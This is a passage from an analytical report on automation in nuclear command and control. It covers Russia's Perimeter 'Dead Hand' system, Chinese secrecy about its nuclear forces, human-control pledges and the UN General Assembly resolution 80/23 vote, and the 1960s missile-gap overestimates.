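The claim is also worrying because, if Khalin is right, a frightened leadership could turn on the automatic mode just by giving an order, even if it is off today. It would probably do so during a crisis, when false alarms and misunderstandings are most dangerous. In 1985, Belyakov was asking for a system that engineers would have had to finish, test and install, which gave Akhromeev and others time to object.

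The automatic mode would also change what the preliminary command means. The threshold for giving it is fairly low because people can still decide against retaliation later. With the automatic mode on, giving the command would be the last human decision. Under Belyakov's proposal, as Podvig reads it, the leadership would presumably give it when the crisis began, rather than after detecting a missile attack, as in the normal procedure. That decision could then come days before any explosion.

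The remaining conditions would still prevent many accidents. A false satellite warning could not by itself cause a launch, because the system would also need evidence of nuclear explosions inside Russia and would have to lose contact with the leadership. But both could happen without an all-out attack. A single warhead might go off by accident, or an enemy might use one or two weapons, and the blast or a cyberattack might cut communications at the same time. An officer in a bunker might treat one detonation as an accident, as Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have done, or might wait an hour to see whether Moscow restored contact, but a machine would do so only if its designers had thought of it.

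### Podvig's reply

Podvig doesn't dispute that the automatic mode Khalin describes is possible. He argues that it is "not an entirely new capability" and makes little difference at a reserve command post. In his view, the automation worth worrying about comes earlier, when machines and officers assess a warning and the leadership gives the preliminary command.

The difference between the modes depends on what the crew at the reserve post is allowed to do. Replacing the officers with an automatic link changes very little if they have orders to turn a key when a red light comes on, but a good deal if they may use their judgment. Podvig has written that how much freedom the crew has is unknown, so neither his view that the difference is small nor Khodorkovsky's view that it is enormous is certain.

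His statement that the mode is not new is harder to reconcile with what he wrote twenty years earlier. In the 2006 post he said that the Soviet Union never built the automatic machine Belyakov wanted. When a reader persisted, he answered that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In 2026 he wrote that the ability to work in automatic mode "existed back in the 1980s as well".

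The two statements are mostly about different things. In 2006 Podvig was using "Perimeter" in the narrow sense of the rockets that carry a launch order, which play no part in deciding whether to send it. In 2026 he was discussing the reserve command post and the procedure as a whole. He explains that once the leadership has given the preliminary command, the procedure could in principle run on confirmation of an attack, with no further human input. (He calls this an "automated mode", although in Khalin's vocabulary it would be automatic; even specialists mix up the two words.) He reads the Belyakov memorandum as showing that Soviet officers never ran the system this way.

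A procedure that could run without people still doesn't show that anyone built equipment to run it that way. Belyakov wanted someone to create the system, Surikov said that his trigger was never realized, and Podvig's own book describes an automatic version that planners abandoned. If they are right, the Soviet Union had the idea and most of the parts in the 1980s but not a finished automatic mode, and the upgrade after 2005 may have added one. Korobushin's interview would support Podvig's later statement, but it is the weaker of the two interviews. Khalin may therefore have revealed more than Podvig thinks, even though Podvig is right that the Dead Hand never went away.

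Podvig's claims about the earlier steps are better supported. Someone has to give the preliminary command before either mode can do anything, and the leaders who give it will be relying on warnings that computers have already graded. Podvig now adds that the false order of the 1970s, which only one missile division obeyed, was an erroneous preliminary command. The episode is a reason to worry about both how the command is sent and how it is received. People in the other divisions caught the mistake, but a command post in automatic mode would presumably have accepted the order and begun monitoring for explosions.

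## Chinese secrecy and selective display

Analysts of Perimeter can compare a secret Soviet memorandum with the recollections of generals and engineers who contradict each other. Nobody has published anything comparable about China, so outsiders have to rely on government policy papers, textbooks the Chinese military wrote for its officers, satellite pictures and American estimates.

### What China discloses and withholds

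The latest official statement is a white paper from November 2025, China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It was China's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. Its section on nuclear policy gives principles on every major subject and very few facts:

| Subject | What the government says | What it leaves out |
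|---|---|---|
| Use | China will never use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances" | Whether it would wait for a warhead to land before firing back |
| Size | It keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" | How many warheads and missiles it has |
| Readiness | It is improving early warning and "rapid response" | Which units are on alert, and how quickly they could fire |
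| Command | Control is "highly centralized", and units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission | Who could give the order if an attack killed the leaders |
| Automation | It is improving "command and control" | Which steps machines carry out |

The Chinese government publicly defends this approach, saying that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most in practice and that its no-first-use pledge is the most practical form of transparency. But rivals mostly want to know how many weapons China has and how ready they are, and a pledge gives them no credible information about either. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks that more detail was never likely. On automation, China has agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this agreement, like the pledge, only states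 a principle.

*Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) uses Chinese military textbooks, histories and newspapers to reconstruct how the land-based missile force receives its orders. Military leaders decided after 1973 that the force should develop an automated command system. During a missile test in October 1985, the force tried out a microcomputer that transmitted the commander's instructions in Chinese characters, and by about 1998 all its units had the system. Distant commanders can watch launch preparations on live video, send orders, and look up intelligence, maps and weather data. They can also skip levels in the chain of command, so headquarters could still reach a launch unit if an attack destroyed the base above it.

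A Chinese missile-force encyclopedia uses "military command automation system" as another name for any system that combines command, control, communications and intelligence, and it lists "human-machine interaction" as one of the characteristics. Russian specialists would call such a system automated, not automatic. A foreign reader who sees the phrase "automated command system" might think of the Dead Hand instead.

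China also has sensors like the ones Surikov's automatic trigger would have needed. It began building a network to detect nuclear explosions in 1974, and its official military glossary lists seismic waves and radiation among the means of detection. These sensors are very weak evidence of an automatic system, because a country that promises to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack needs to know when one has happened, whether a person or a machine then gives the order.

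Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders have authorized subordinates to launch if an attack kills the leaders. When they had to choose between strict control and a force more likely to survive, they chose control. They kept warheads separate from missiles even after they probably had technical locks that made this unnecessary. That practice made the force slower and more vulnerable, so it is stronger evidence of the leaders' preferences than any pledge. It suggests that they would be reluctant to leave a launch decision to a machine, or at least would have been in 2019.

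The Washington Times (2019) printed a reply to Cunningham that praised her research but called the mainstream view behind it "almost certainly wrong". According to the reply, China and Russia protect their command arrangements with deliberate lies, so analysts shouldn't trust open sources. Cunningham later answered a similar doubt in an interview with ChinaTalk. She said that armed forces have to teach their own people and that, at least ten years ago, some Chinese bookstores sold the books they used.

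A Chinese military textbook full of false procedures would confuse the officers who had to follow it, but a textbook can leave things out. An officer in a missile battalion, for example, doesn't need to know what happens if the whole Politburo dies. The textbooks are therefore good evidence about how orders normally travel, but much weaker evidence that no hidden backup exists.

### Why China might keep quiet

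The simplest explanation is that secrecy protects a small force. Cunningham reports a calculation by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang that in 2010 China had a 38% chance of successfully retaliating against the continental United States from its everyday alert status, and a 90% chance from full alert. Such a country could lose its deterrent by revealing where its launchers were or when they went on alert. The fear persists, and Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies that found military researchers worried that American AI could help find and strike the missiles.

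If China were secretive mainly to protect its arsenal, it should guard locations more closely than totals and become less secretive as the arsenal becomes harder to destroy. The arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620 (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*), but the government still doesn't publish a number. That counts somewhat against this explanation, although Chinese leaders may not consider the arsenal safe yet.

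China may also be hiding weaknesses in its early warning and communications. In 2019 Cunningham counted three large warning radars and no warning satellites. Officers can carry orders in person to a land-based missile unit that has lost contact, but not to a submarine at sea. An enemy who knew which link was weakest would attack it first. A government that kept quiet to prevent this would have good reason to show off a weak link once engineers had fixed it. So if China began to publicize its warning satellites while still refusing to say how many missiles it has, that would suggest it had been quiet about early warning because early warning was poor.

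Another possibility is that China wants rivals to be uncertain. Brown (2021), in *Understanding the Risks and Realities of China's Nuclear Forces*, calls "purposeful ambiguity" integral to China's approach to nuclear deterrence. An enemy who doesn't know how many missiles would survive an attack has reason to be careful, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. The best evidence that the ambiguity is deliberate would be an internal instruction to keep foreigners guessing about a particular subject. Without one, analysts could check whether China is vaguest about what would worry a rival most.

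China's response to the discovery of its silos doesn't fit very well with the idea that it uses secrecy to deter by creating doubt. Foreign researchers revealed large new silo fields in 2021. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) recounts that the government said nothing, state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied that China was expanding its forces significantly. A government that wanted to create doubt would have done better to let people worry about the silos.

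Perhaps nobody decided to be silent about automation in particular, and officials are only repeating established language out of habit. The nuclear passages of China's 2019 defense white paper mostly repeated those of 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*. When a reporter asked about a missile test in July 2026, a defense spokesman gave nearly the same sentences about self-defense and minimum levels that appear in the 2025 white paper. Compartmentation, the practice of telling people only what their own job requires, would strengthen this habit, because officials can't disclose what they haven't been told. Semafor reported that Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks many top Chinese officials and experts don't know the government's nuclear strategy.

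The clearest sign that China keeps nuclear secrets out of habit would be secrecy that no longer protects anything. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, Marshal Lin Biao put the Chinese armed forces on alert, including the first nuclear missile units. Cunningham found very little reliable information about what those units did, though their missiles can't have mattered militarily for decades. This supports habit as an explanation, but the party may also find the episode embarrassing, because Lin was Mao's chosen successor and the alert happened during the Cultural Revolution.

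Zhao doubts that the buildup carries a coherent message. He argues that politics drives it, because Xi Jinping expects a larger arsenal to change how Americans see the balance of power and has let the military build quickly while traditional nuclear experts have lost influence. He calls the resulting policy "less cohesive, less coherent" than before. He points out that China didn't expand its forces much after Ronald Reagan announced a missile defense program in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Fixed silos are also a poor way to get past missile defenses. Shortly before the silos came to light, senior Chinese experts were still arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible. And if American weapons were the main reason for the buildup, the Chinese government could have said so and put pressure on Washington.

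Zhang makes a good case that China sizes its force against whichever country its leaders see as the main adversary. The United States was almost an ally in the 1980s and became the main adversary only after 2011, so China had less reason to react in 1983 or 2002. Zhang thinks the leadership set the scale of the new force in 2015 and 2016, mainly because it feared that the old one wouldn't survive an American attack.

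But this doesn't explain the windmills. The 2025 white paper blames American missile defenses, including the planned Golden Dome system, as Zhao would expect of a government with a military motive. It came four years after the discovery of the silos, though, and still doesn't admit to a large buildup.

If Zhao is right, outsiders should find contradictions between China's stated goals and its weapons, or between one official text and another. Cunningham already sees some, since silos and non-stealthy bombers aren't especially good at surviving an attack or at striking first. Zhao (2024), in *Chinese Nuclear Policy*, notes that a "high-level" strategic deterrent system replaced the traditional phrase "lean and effective" in 2021. The 2025 white paper went back to "lean and effective". That could be incoherence, or the government could be using a modest phrase for foreign readers. Zhao (2026),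 in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, similarly thinks the whole nuclear rivalry owes more to gaps in perception than to deliberate design.

These explanations can all be partly true. Habit and the wish to protect the force seem to best explain China's silence about nuclear command, because they would apply to every detail of the system. The denial of the silos is harder to explain without political motives.

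### Missiles on display

China sometimes chooses to display its weapons. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, the first such test there since the 1980s, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). China notified some countries in advance, and the 2025 white paper lists the notification as a confidence-building measure.

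The launch showed that the missile worked and that China was willing to let others watch it fly. It couldn't show how China would order a launch in a war, because the crew presumably knew the date and nobody was attacking its communications. In the Soviet exercise of November 1984, a command rocket relayed the launch order to a second missile, so the flights were evidence about the command system. Outsiders would learn much more from a similar Chinese test than they did from this launch.

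On September 3, 2025, China paraded nuclear missiles through Beijing. They included the DF-61, a land-based intercontinental missile pictured in Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025), and a new version of the older DF-31, mentioned in Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026). The parade showed that China has these types, or at least wants people to think so, since a canister on a truck may be empty. It didn't show how many China has built, how many warheads each one carries, whether any are on alert or who would order a launch.

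Even a public test can leave basic facts in dispute. On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. A defense ministry spokesman said the advance notice demonstrated "openness and transparency" (Xinhua, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026). The U.S. State Department complained that the notice came only hours beforehand and lacked key details (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026).

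Analysts disagree about which missile the submarine launched. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) says the missile flew more than 7,200 kilometers and was probably a JL-2. The Pentagon believes China has already replaced all its deployed JL-2s with a longer-range type. *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (Guo and Liang, 2026) quotes a Chinese military expert who thought the test missile was the submarine-launched one shown in the 2025 parade, and that its range was probably more than 8,000 kilometers.

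Cunningham thinks the difficulty of communicating with submarines may lead China's leaders to consider letting a crew fire on its own authority if it loses contact. Outside observers cannot tell from a scheduled test what the leaders have decided.

In each case China showed off missiles and revealed almost nothing about command, much as Holmes thinks it does with its destroyers.

### The tunnels and the 3,000 warheads

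China hides so much about its nuclear arsenal that outsiders have to guess its size, and one well-known estimate was far too high. Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former top Pentagon official, spent three years with his students studying the tunnels in which China hides its missiles. They translated hundreds of documents, searched satellite images and obtained restricted Chinese military texts, according to The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets*. The tunnels, which the Chinese called the "Underground Great Wall", ran for thousands of miles. In 2011 the study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, a figure that spread through reports such as Fox Business' *China's Nuclear Arsenal 'Many Times Larger' Than Previously Thought*.

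U.S. intelligence then estimated that China had around 300 warheads. Karber asked why China would need so many tunnels for so few warheads. A 2011 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment answered that a country as worried about attack as China might well dig 3,000 miles of tunnels to protect a small force. Long tunnels make a few missiles harder to find, so China had a strong reason to dig whether it had 300 warheads or 3,000, and the length of the tunnels was poor evidence for the larger number.

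The Federation of American Scientists' *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (2011) pointed out that there was no public evidence that China had produced anywhere near enough fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that makes a bomb explode, for 3,000 weapons. It judged the estimate to be about ten times too high. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a specialist blog, objected that Karber had ignored U.S. government estimates of China's plutonium. Zhang's *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* added that the study had extrapolated from decades-old estimates.

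No later official American estimate has come close to 3,000 warheads. The Pentagon put the arsenal in the low 200s in 2020, at 500 in 2023 and at around 600 in 2025, and it expects a little over 1,000 by 2030. These are also estimates of a secret number, so the shortage of fissile material is the stronger argument against Karber's figure.

Secrecy can also make estimates too low. In 2021, U.S. intelligence expected China to at least double its stockpile over the next decade. Brown called doubts about this forecast understandable but considered such growth possible. According to the Pentagon's figures, China had more than doubled its arsenal by 2023.

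Claims about automation are even harder to check, because automation doesn't require anything as scarce as plutonium. A program that grades missile warnings needs only ordinary computers, and a circuit that completes a launch order could fit in a cabinet. While Karber's critics could show that 3,000 warheads were practically impossible, nobody can rule out an automatic launch system that way, though this doesn't show that China has built one.

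### Launch on warning as a motive to automate

The most useful indirect evidence is China's reported move toward launch on warning. In 2021 the Pentagon said some missile brigades were taking turns on "high alert duty", which apparently meant keeping a battalion ready to launch. In 2022 it said China was putting launch on warning into practice. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the reference to early warning and rapid response in China's white paper fits these reports but doesn't confirm them.

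Liang reports that U.S. intelligence believes a third of the silos at China's new bases contain missiles. With about 320 silos, that would be just over 100 missiles. Outsiders can count silos from space but can't easily see what is inside them.

Launch on warning gives a government a reason to automate because it leaves little time to respond. A missile from the continental United States would take roughly half an hour to reach China. In that time, sensors would have to detect it, officers confirm the attack, the Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission agree on a response, and the order reach the silos. If the leaders insist on making the decision themselves, engineers can save time only on detecting the missile, confirming the attack and transmitting the order.

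China might, for example, use machines to combine radar and satellite data. Its existing network can already send an order from headquarters straight to a launch company. Kania, who studies Chinese military technology, found early signs of interest in using AI for early warning and decision support, but this was research and doesn't prove that the military uses AI for either purpose. If Chinese researchers are right that American AI could expose China's missiles, the pressure to respond quickly will grow.

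All this makes automation more likely in how China assesses warnings and sends orders, but it is a weaker reason to expect a Chinese Dead Hand. Soviet designers built Perimeter partly so that leaders could wait for proof of an attack. A country ready to launch before enemy warheads arrive has less need for a machine that retaliates after its leaders are dead, although it might want one in case the warning fails.

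China may also be acquiring the ability to launch on warning without having decided to use it. Cunningham points out that early-warning systems take so long to build that the evidence would look the same whether or not China had made that decision. Some Chinese strategists doubt that launch on warning is compatible with the no-first-use pledge, and others worry about false alarms. David Logan and Phillip Saunders found some evidence that the regiments that handle warheads now answer to the central depot instead of the missile bases. They suggest that China may be tightening central control as it spreads its warheads more widely.

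Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that Chinese computers assess missile warnings with little human checking, and thinks a Chinese move to a launch-on-warning posture is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false. Proof of such a move would raise the estimate to 33%. Evidence short of proof should raise it less. Chinese officials' silence shouldn't change the estimate, because they would probably say nothing about such a system whether or not they had one.

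China's silence might be weak evidence that it has no automatic retaliation system, since a government that built one to deter a decapitation strike would have reason to announce it, as Belyakov proposed. The evidence is weak because China also has reason not to alarm its rivals and rarely discusses any part of its command system.

### Other nuclear states also hide their command systems

A defender of Chinese policy could reply that other nuclear states hide these things too. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* (Hayes, 2021) calls command systems one of the least known parts of nuclear forces in the region. In 2011 the Federation of American Scientists noted that most nuclear states keep their warhead numbers secret. The United States will neither confirm nor deny that a particular submarine carries nuclear weapons. In December 2025 Australian defense officials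 admitted that this policy means American nuclear weapons might one day be in Australian docks without their knowledge.

China's silence about the inner workings of its nuclear command is weak evidence of automation, because every government has reason to hide them. An analyst who treats that silence as a sign of automation would have to draw the same conclusion about every other nuclear state.

The reply is weaker for weapon numbers and accidents. The United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range weapons for years under New START, which expired in February 2026. China was never part of that treaty. Podvig was able to reconstruct one of the American false alarms of June 1980 in detail from public information. For China, Cunningham found only one known incident involving nuclear command, the alert of 1969. China may have had few dangerous false alarms because it kept its warheads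 in storage. As more Chinese missiles go on alert, false alarms will become more dangerous, and foreigners may never hear about them.

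## Pledges and United Nations votes on human control

China has agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, one of the few statements by its government that bear directly on automation. Such a promise is also a signal, but it is meant to reassure other countries rather than frighten them. A government that relied heavily on machines would have almost as much reason to make it as one that didn't, because the promise is easy to make and rivals who fear that a computer could launch weapons without human approval may build more weapons or act early in a crisis.

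A promise of human control is somewhat better evidence than a boast about a doomsday machine, because rivals share an interest in avoiding an accidental war. A government that makes this promise also gives up some deterrence, since it can't easily warn rivals afterward that a computer will retaliate. The promise is therefore slight evidence against a plan to use automation as a deterrent, and weaker evidence against automation that nobody meant to advertise, such as software that grades missile warnings.

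### What the leaders promised

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed on November 16, 2024 that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes this statement. The statement covers only the decision, which is one of the five steps in nuclear command. Machines could still detect an attack, judge how serious it is, plan the response and transmit the order. In June 1980, a faulty chip led American bomber crews to start their engines even though officers kept control of every decision.

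The pledge's wording may permit automatic retaliation, because a leader who switched on an automatic mode during a crisis could say that he had made the decision himself, a few days in advance. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the pledge.

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge in 2022. They repeated it in October 2025 in a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), so Donald Trump's administration has kept the Biden administration's commitment.

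| Text | Key words | Warning and assessment | Decision | Sending the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Covered, if "critical" | Covered | Covered, if "critical" |
| United States and China, 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
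| General Assembly, 2025 | "Human control and oversight" over command, control and communications systems | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Each government can decide for itself which actions count as "critical." But the three-power pledge at least covers the assessment of warnings, where Podvig finds automation most worrying.

At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a similar text promising human control and involvement "for all actions" concerning nuclear use, as GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) reported. China did not sign it, but two months later Xi accepted the narrower wording. Perhaps China wanted to keep the option of using machines for warning and assessment, which would fit its apparent move toward launch on warning.

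China may also have disliked the forum, or preferred to make the concession directly to the United States. At the next summit in the series, in A Coruña, Spain, both countries declined to join the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The United States had made the broader nuclear pledge years earlier, so refusing to sign a summit text doesn't show which part a government objects to.

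There is some evidence of Chinese and Russian interest in using AI for the steps that the Biden–Xi wording leaves open. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. In it, Chinese sources emphasize better strategic early warning and AI for command and decision-making, while Russian sources mention detecting threats, predicting damage and helping to plan retaliation. The comparison covers what people in each country discuss, which may be far ahead of what their armed forces have installed.

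Unlike the United States, Britain, France and China, Russia had made no pledge of human control when the General Assembly took up the subject in 2025. The missing pledge could mean that Russia wants to keep an automatic mode, but it is weak evidence of automation because Russia may have other reasons to withhold it. Russian officials benefit when foreigners believe in the Dead Hand, and a promise of human control would weaken that belief whether or not an automatic mode exists. Russia could also be saving the promise to trade for something else.

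### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico began consultations on a resolution in July 2025, and the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on December 1. The Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons, but the resolution isn't legally binding.

The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, which means explaining how it works in practice as well as endorsing it. The policies should state that systems using AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments are to report these measures to relevant forums voluntarily and without harming their national security, a condition that would let them withhold nearly everything.

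The paragraph demanding human control applies to all command systems, but the paragraph requesting published policies applies only to systems that "integrate artificial intelligence". RSIS, a research school in Singapore, counts only machine-learning systems as AI in this context, not rule-based ones. A government using that definition could publish a policy on AI without mentioning a 1980s circuit that launches missiles when its sensors detect explosions.

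The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor.

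### The reasons governments gave

Russia explained its vote on October 30, 2025, in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature". He said that nuclear uses of AI shouldn't be discussed separately from strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. He also objected that governments had no shared definition of AI or human control, so any declaration would be "speculative in nature". He did not say whether humans control Russia's nuclear weapons.

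The complaint about definitions has merit, since even specialists use these terms inconsistently. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records similar complaints from governments with quite different positions. Switzerland voted for the resolution but said it did not address what is specific about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. India abstained partly because of the lack of common understanding, and stated that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans".

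But Russia could have said as much as India did. Russian engineers already distinguish automated from automatic systems, so Russia could have described its own system without waiting for other countries to agree on terms.

The United States, Britain and France objected for a different reason, saying the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their own pledge. This is a weak reason for opposing a resolution whose main demand they say they already meet, especially since its preamble mentions that AI could help verify disarmament. Japan had a similar concern about balance but abstained, and Australia also wanted more about AI's opportunities but voted yes.

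China also explained its vote, but RSIS reports only that its reasoning was "similar to that of the other" nuclear-weapon states. This leaves China's reasons unclear, since Russia and the Western powers gave different ones. China may also have objected to resolution 80/23's request that governments publish their policies, because its delegate, objecting to a separate Japanese resolution, said that transparency measures should be voluntary and fit each country's conditions. According to RSIS, Pakistan argued that resolution 80/23 ignored risks outside command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and what they disclose.

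### Why the votes say little about automation

A vote against human control does not prove that a government has something to hide. The United States, Britain and France voted the same way as Russia while promising human control. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against, and they have no nuclear weapons to automate.

A rough calculation shows that Russia's no vote is only weak evidence of an automatic mode. Five of the other eight nuclear-armed states, or about 63%, also voted no. If none of the eight has an automatic mode, and a state with one would be certain to vote no, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. An analyst who thought there was a 20% chance of an automatic mode in Russia would then raise the estimate to 29%. These assumptions make the vote about as informative as it reasonably could be. The estimate would rise by less if some states with an automatic mode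 would abstain to avoid attention, or vote yes and keep the mode secret.

Russia also voted against two other resolutions in the same session, a general one on military AI, which passed 167 to 5, and one on autonomous weapons, which passed 164 to 6. The United States opposed both too. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared the general resolution would lead to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. A government that objects to UN rules on AI in general will probably object to rules on nuclear AI, however its own command system works.

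France and Britain opposed neither of those resolutions, so they fit the pattern of objecting only to proposals about nuclear command better than Russia does. The much more likely explanation for their objections is that both governments dislike having the General Assembly tell them how to run their deterrents.

A separate vote on the demand for human control would have been more useful, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a disarmament group's record of the session, lists separate votes on only two other paragraphs. One was about the technical limits of AI. The other, which the Assembly approved by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions, put the subject on the agenda for 2026. So although the United States, Britain, France and Russia had all requested votes on the text, they never had to vote on human control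 separately from the rest of the resolution.

China's abstention is no more revealing. The preamble takes note of China's 2024 promise and urges "other similar explicit declarations", so China abstained on a text that treated its promise as something of an example. India also abstained while publicly making much the same promise, which weakens the case for reading China's abstention as a retreat.

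### The follow-up in 2026

The resolution placed the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement that left open whether future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The talks are further evidence that both governments resist binding rules on military AI generally, although they were not about nuclear command.

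In early December, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Their appeal may make it more embarrassing for Russia to say nothing. It adds no information about Russian or Chinese systems, because those countries don't operate them.

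### Pledges that would carry information

A promise of human control would be better evidence if it were more specific. Russia could declare, for example, that no command missile can fly until an officer at a reserve command post decides to fire it, and that the post has no automatic mode. A leaked manual or another article by someone like Khalin could then contradict that declaration, whereas only a launch is likely to contradict a general promise of "human control".

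Published procedures would be stronger evidence than pledges. If the procedures were false, the government would have to train its officers on a second, secret version, and any of them could expose the lie. The procedures could specify who checks a computer's warning, what independent data that person sees, and whether a crew that has lost contact with the capital may refuse to launch. The government could leave out frequencies, codes and sensor locations, though it might also want to keep its rules for lost contact secret.

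Inspections could not easily confirm a pledge of human control. ORF notes that non-nuclear states worry about the difficulty of verifying how far AI has entered command systems, and the same problem applies to simpler machines. Foreign officers could watch a crew turn its keys at a command post without learning whether a hidden circuit can do the same job. They also couldn't rule out that someone would switch on an automatic mode after they left.

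Governments could instead exchange records of past false alarms, including what the computer reported, who doubted it and how long the doubt took to resolve. A rival could check part of such a record, because it knows what it launched that day, and the record would show how people and machines had worked together. China has disclosed almost no such records, so even one detailed account would be informative. A government sharing one would need to trust its rival, since it would be admitting that its warning system had failed.

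Russia's explanation of its vote suggests an easier test. Its delegate said that nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves, as part of strategic stability, after agreeing on terms. The United States could offer those talks and begin with the Russian distinction between "automated" and "automatic". If Russia accepted, the other governments might at least learn what it means by those words. If it refused, its objections to the resolution would look more like excuses, although it might be refusing because of Ukraine or missile defense rather than because of its nuclear command systems.

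## Past cases in which the truth later came out

Nobody outside Russia or China can yet verify statements about their nuclear command. Some older signals are easier to judge because satellites, an invasion or opened archives later revealed the truth. American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force around 1960 and Iraq's weapons in 2002, and they seem to have underestimated Soviet fear in 1984. Allied analysts who listened to German radio during the Second World War were fairly accurate, but they had advantages that people studying nuclear command mostly lack.

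### Khrushchev's missiles

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). This was true, and two days later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch site. On February 5, 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and that this was "not just rhetoric". It was mostly rhetoric, because in the middle of 1961 the Soviet Union still had only four ICBM launchers, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of histories and declassified documents from the CIA. Foreigners could check the claim about a test, but not the one about factories.

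Khrushchev had given the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms, and the boast about missiles made that ultimatum sound more serious. Soviet secrecy made the claim hard to check, because foreigners could not enter most of the country. It also hid the reason the Soviets had so few missiles. Their first ICBM was a good rocket but a poor weapon, because its fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long and it needed an enormous amount of support equipment. Soviet leaders therefore decided to limit its deployment while engineers worked on better types.

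American agencies didn't know about that decision. In February 1960 they approved these forecasts of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have:

| Date | Actual number | Air Force forecast | Forecast of most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Khrushchev's speeches were partly responsible, since a CIA paper of June 1959 had accepted as fact that mass production was under way. Better evidence also misled the forecasters. Soviet engineers kept testing the first missile, as one would expect if the country were about to deploy it widely.

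They had also started from a high number. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account Bird and Bird reprint, traces it to an earlier scare about bombers. American studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to hit all the targets that mattered, so intelligence officers predicted about 500. When the bombers failed to appear, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. The Air Force had reason to accept Soviet boasts, because it already expected a large Soviet force and could use one to justify money for its own bombers and missiles. A 1968 paper in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* argues that the official estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The CIA had an interest in that conclusion, although politicians and newspapers did exaggerate the Soviet statements further.

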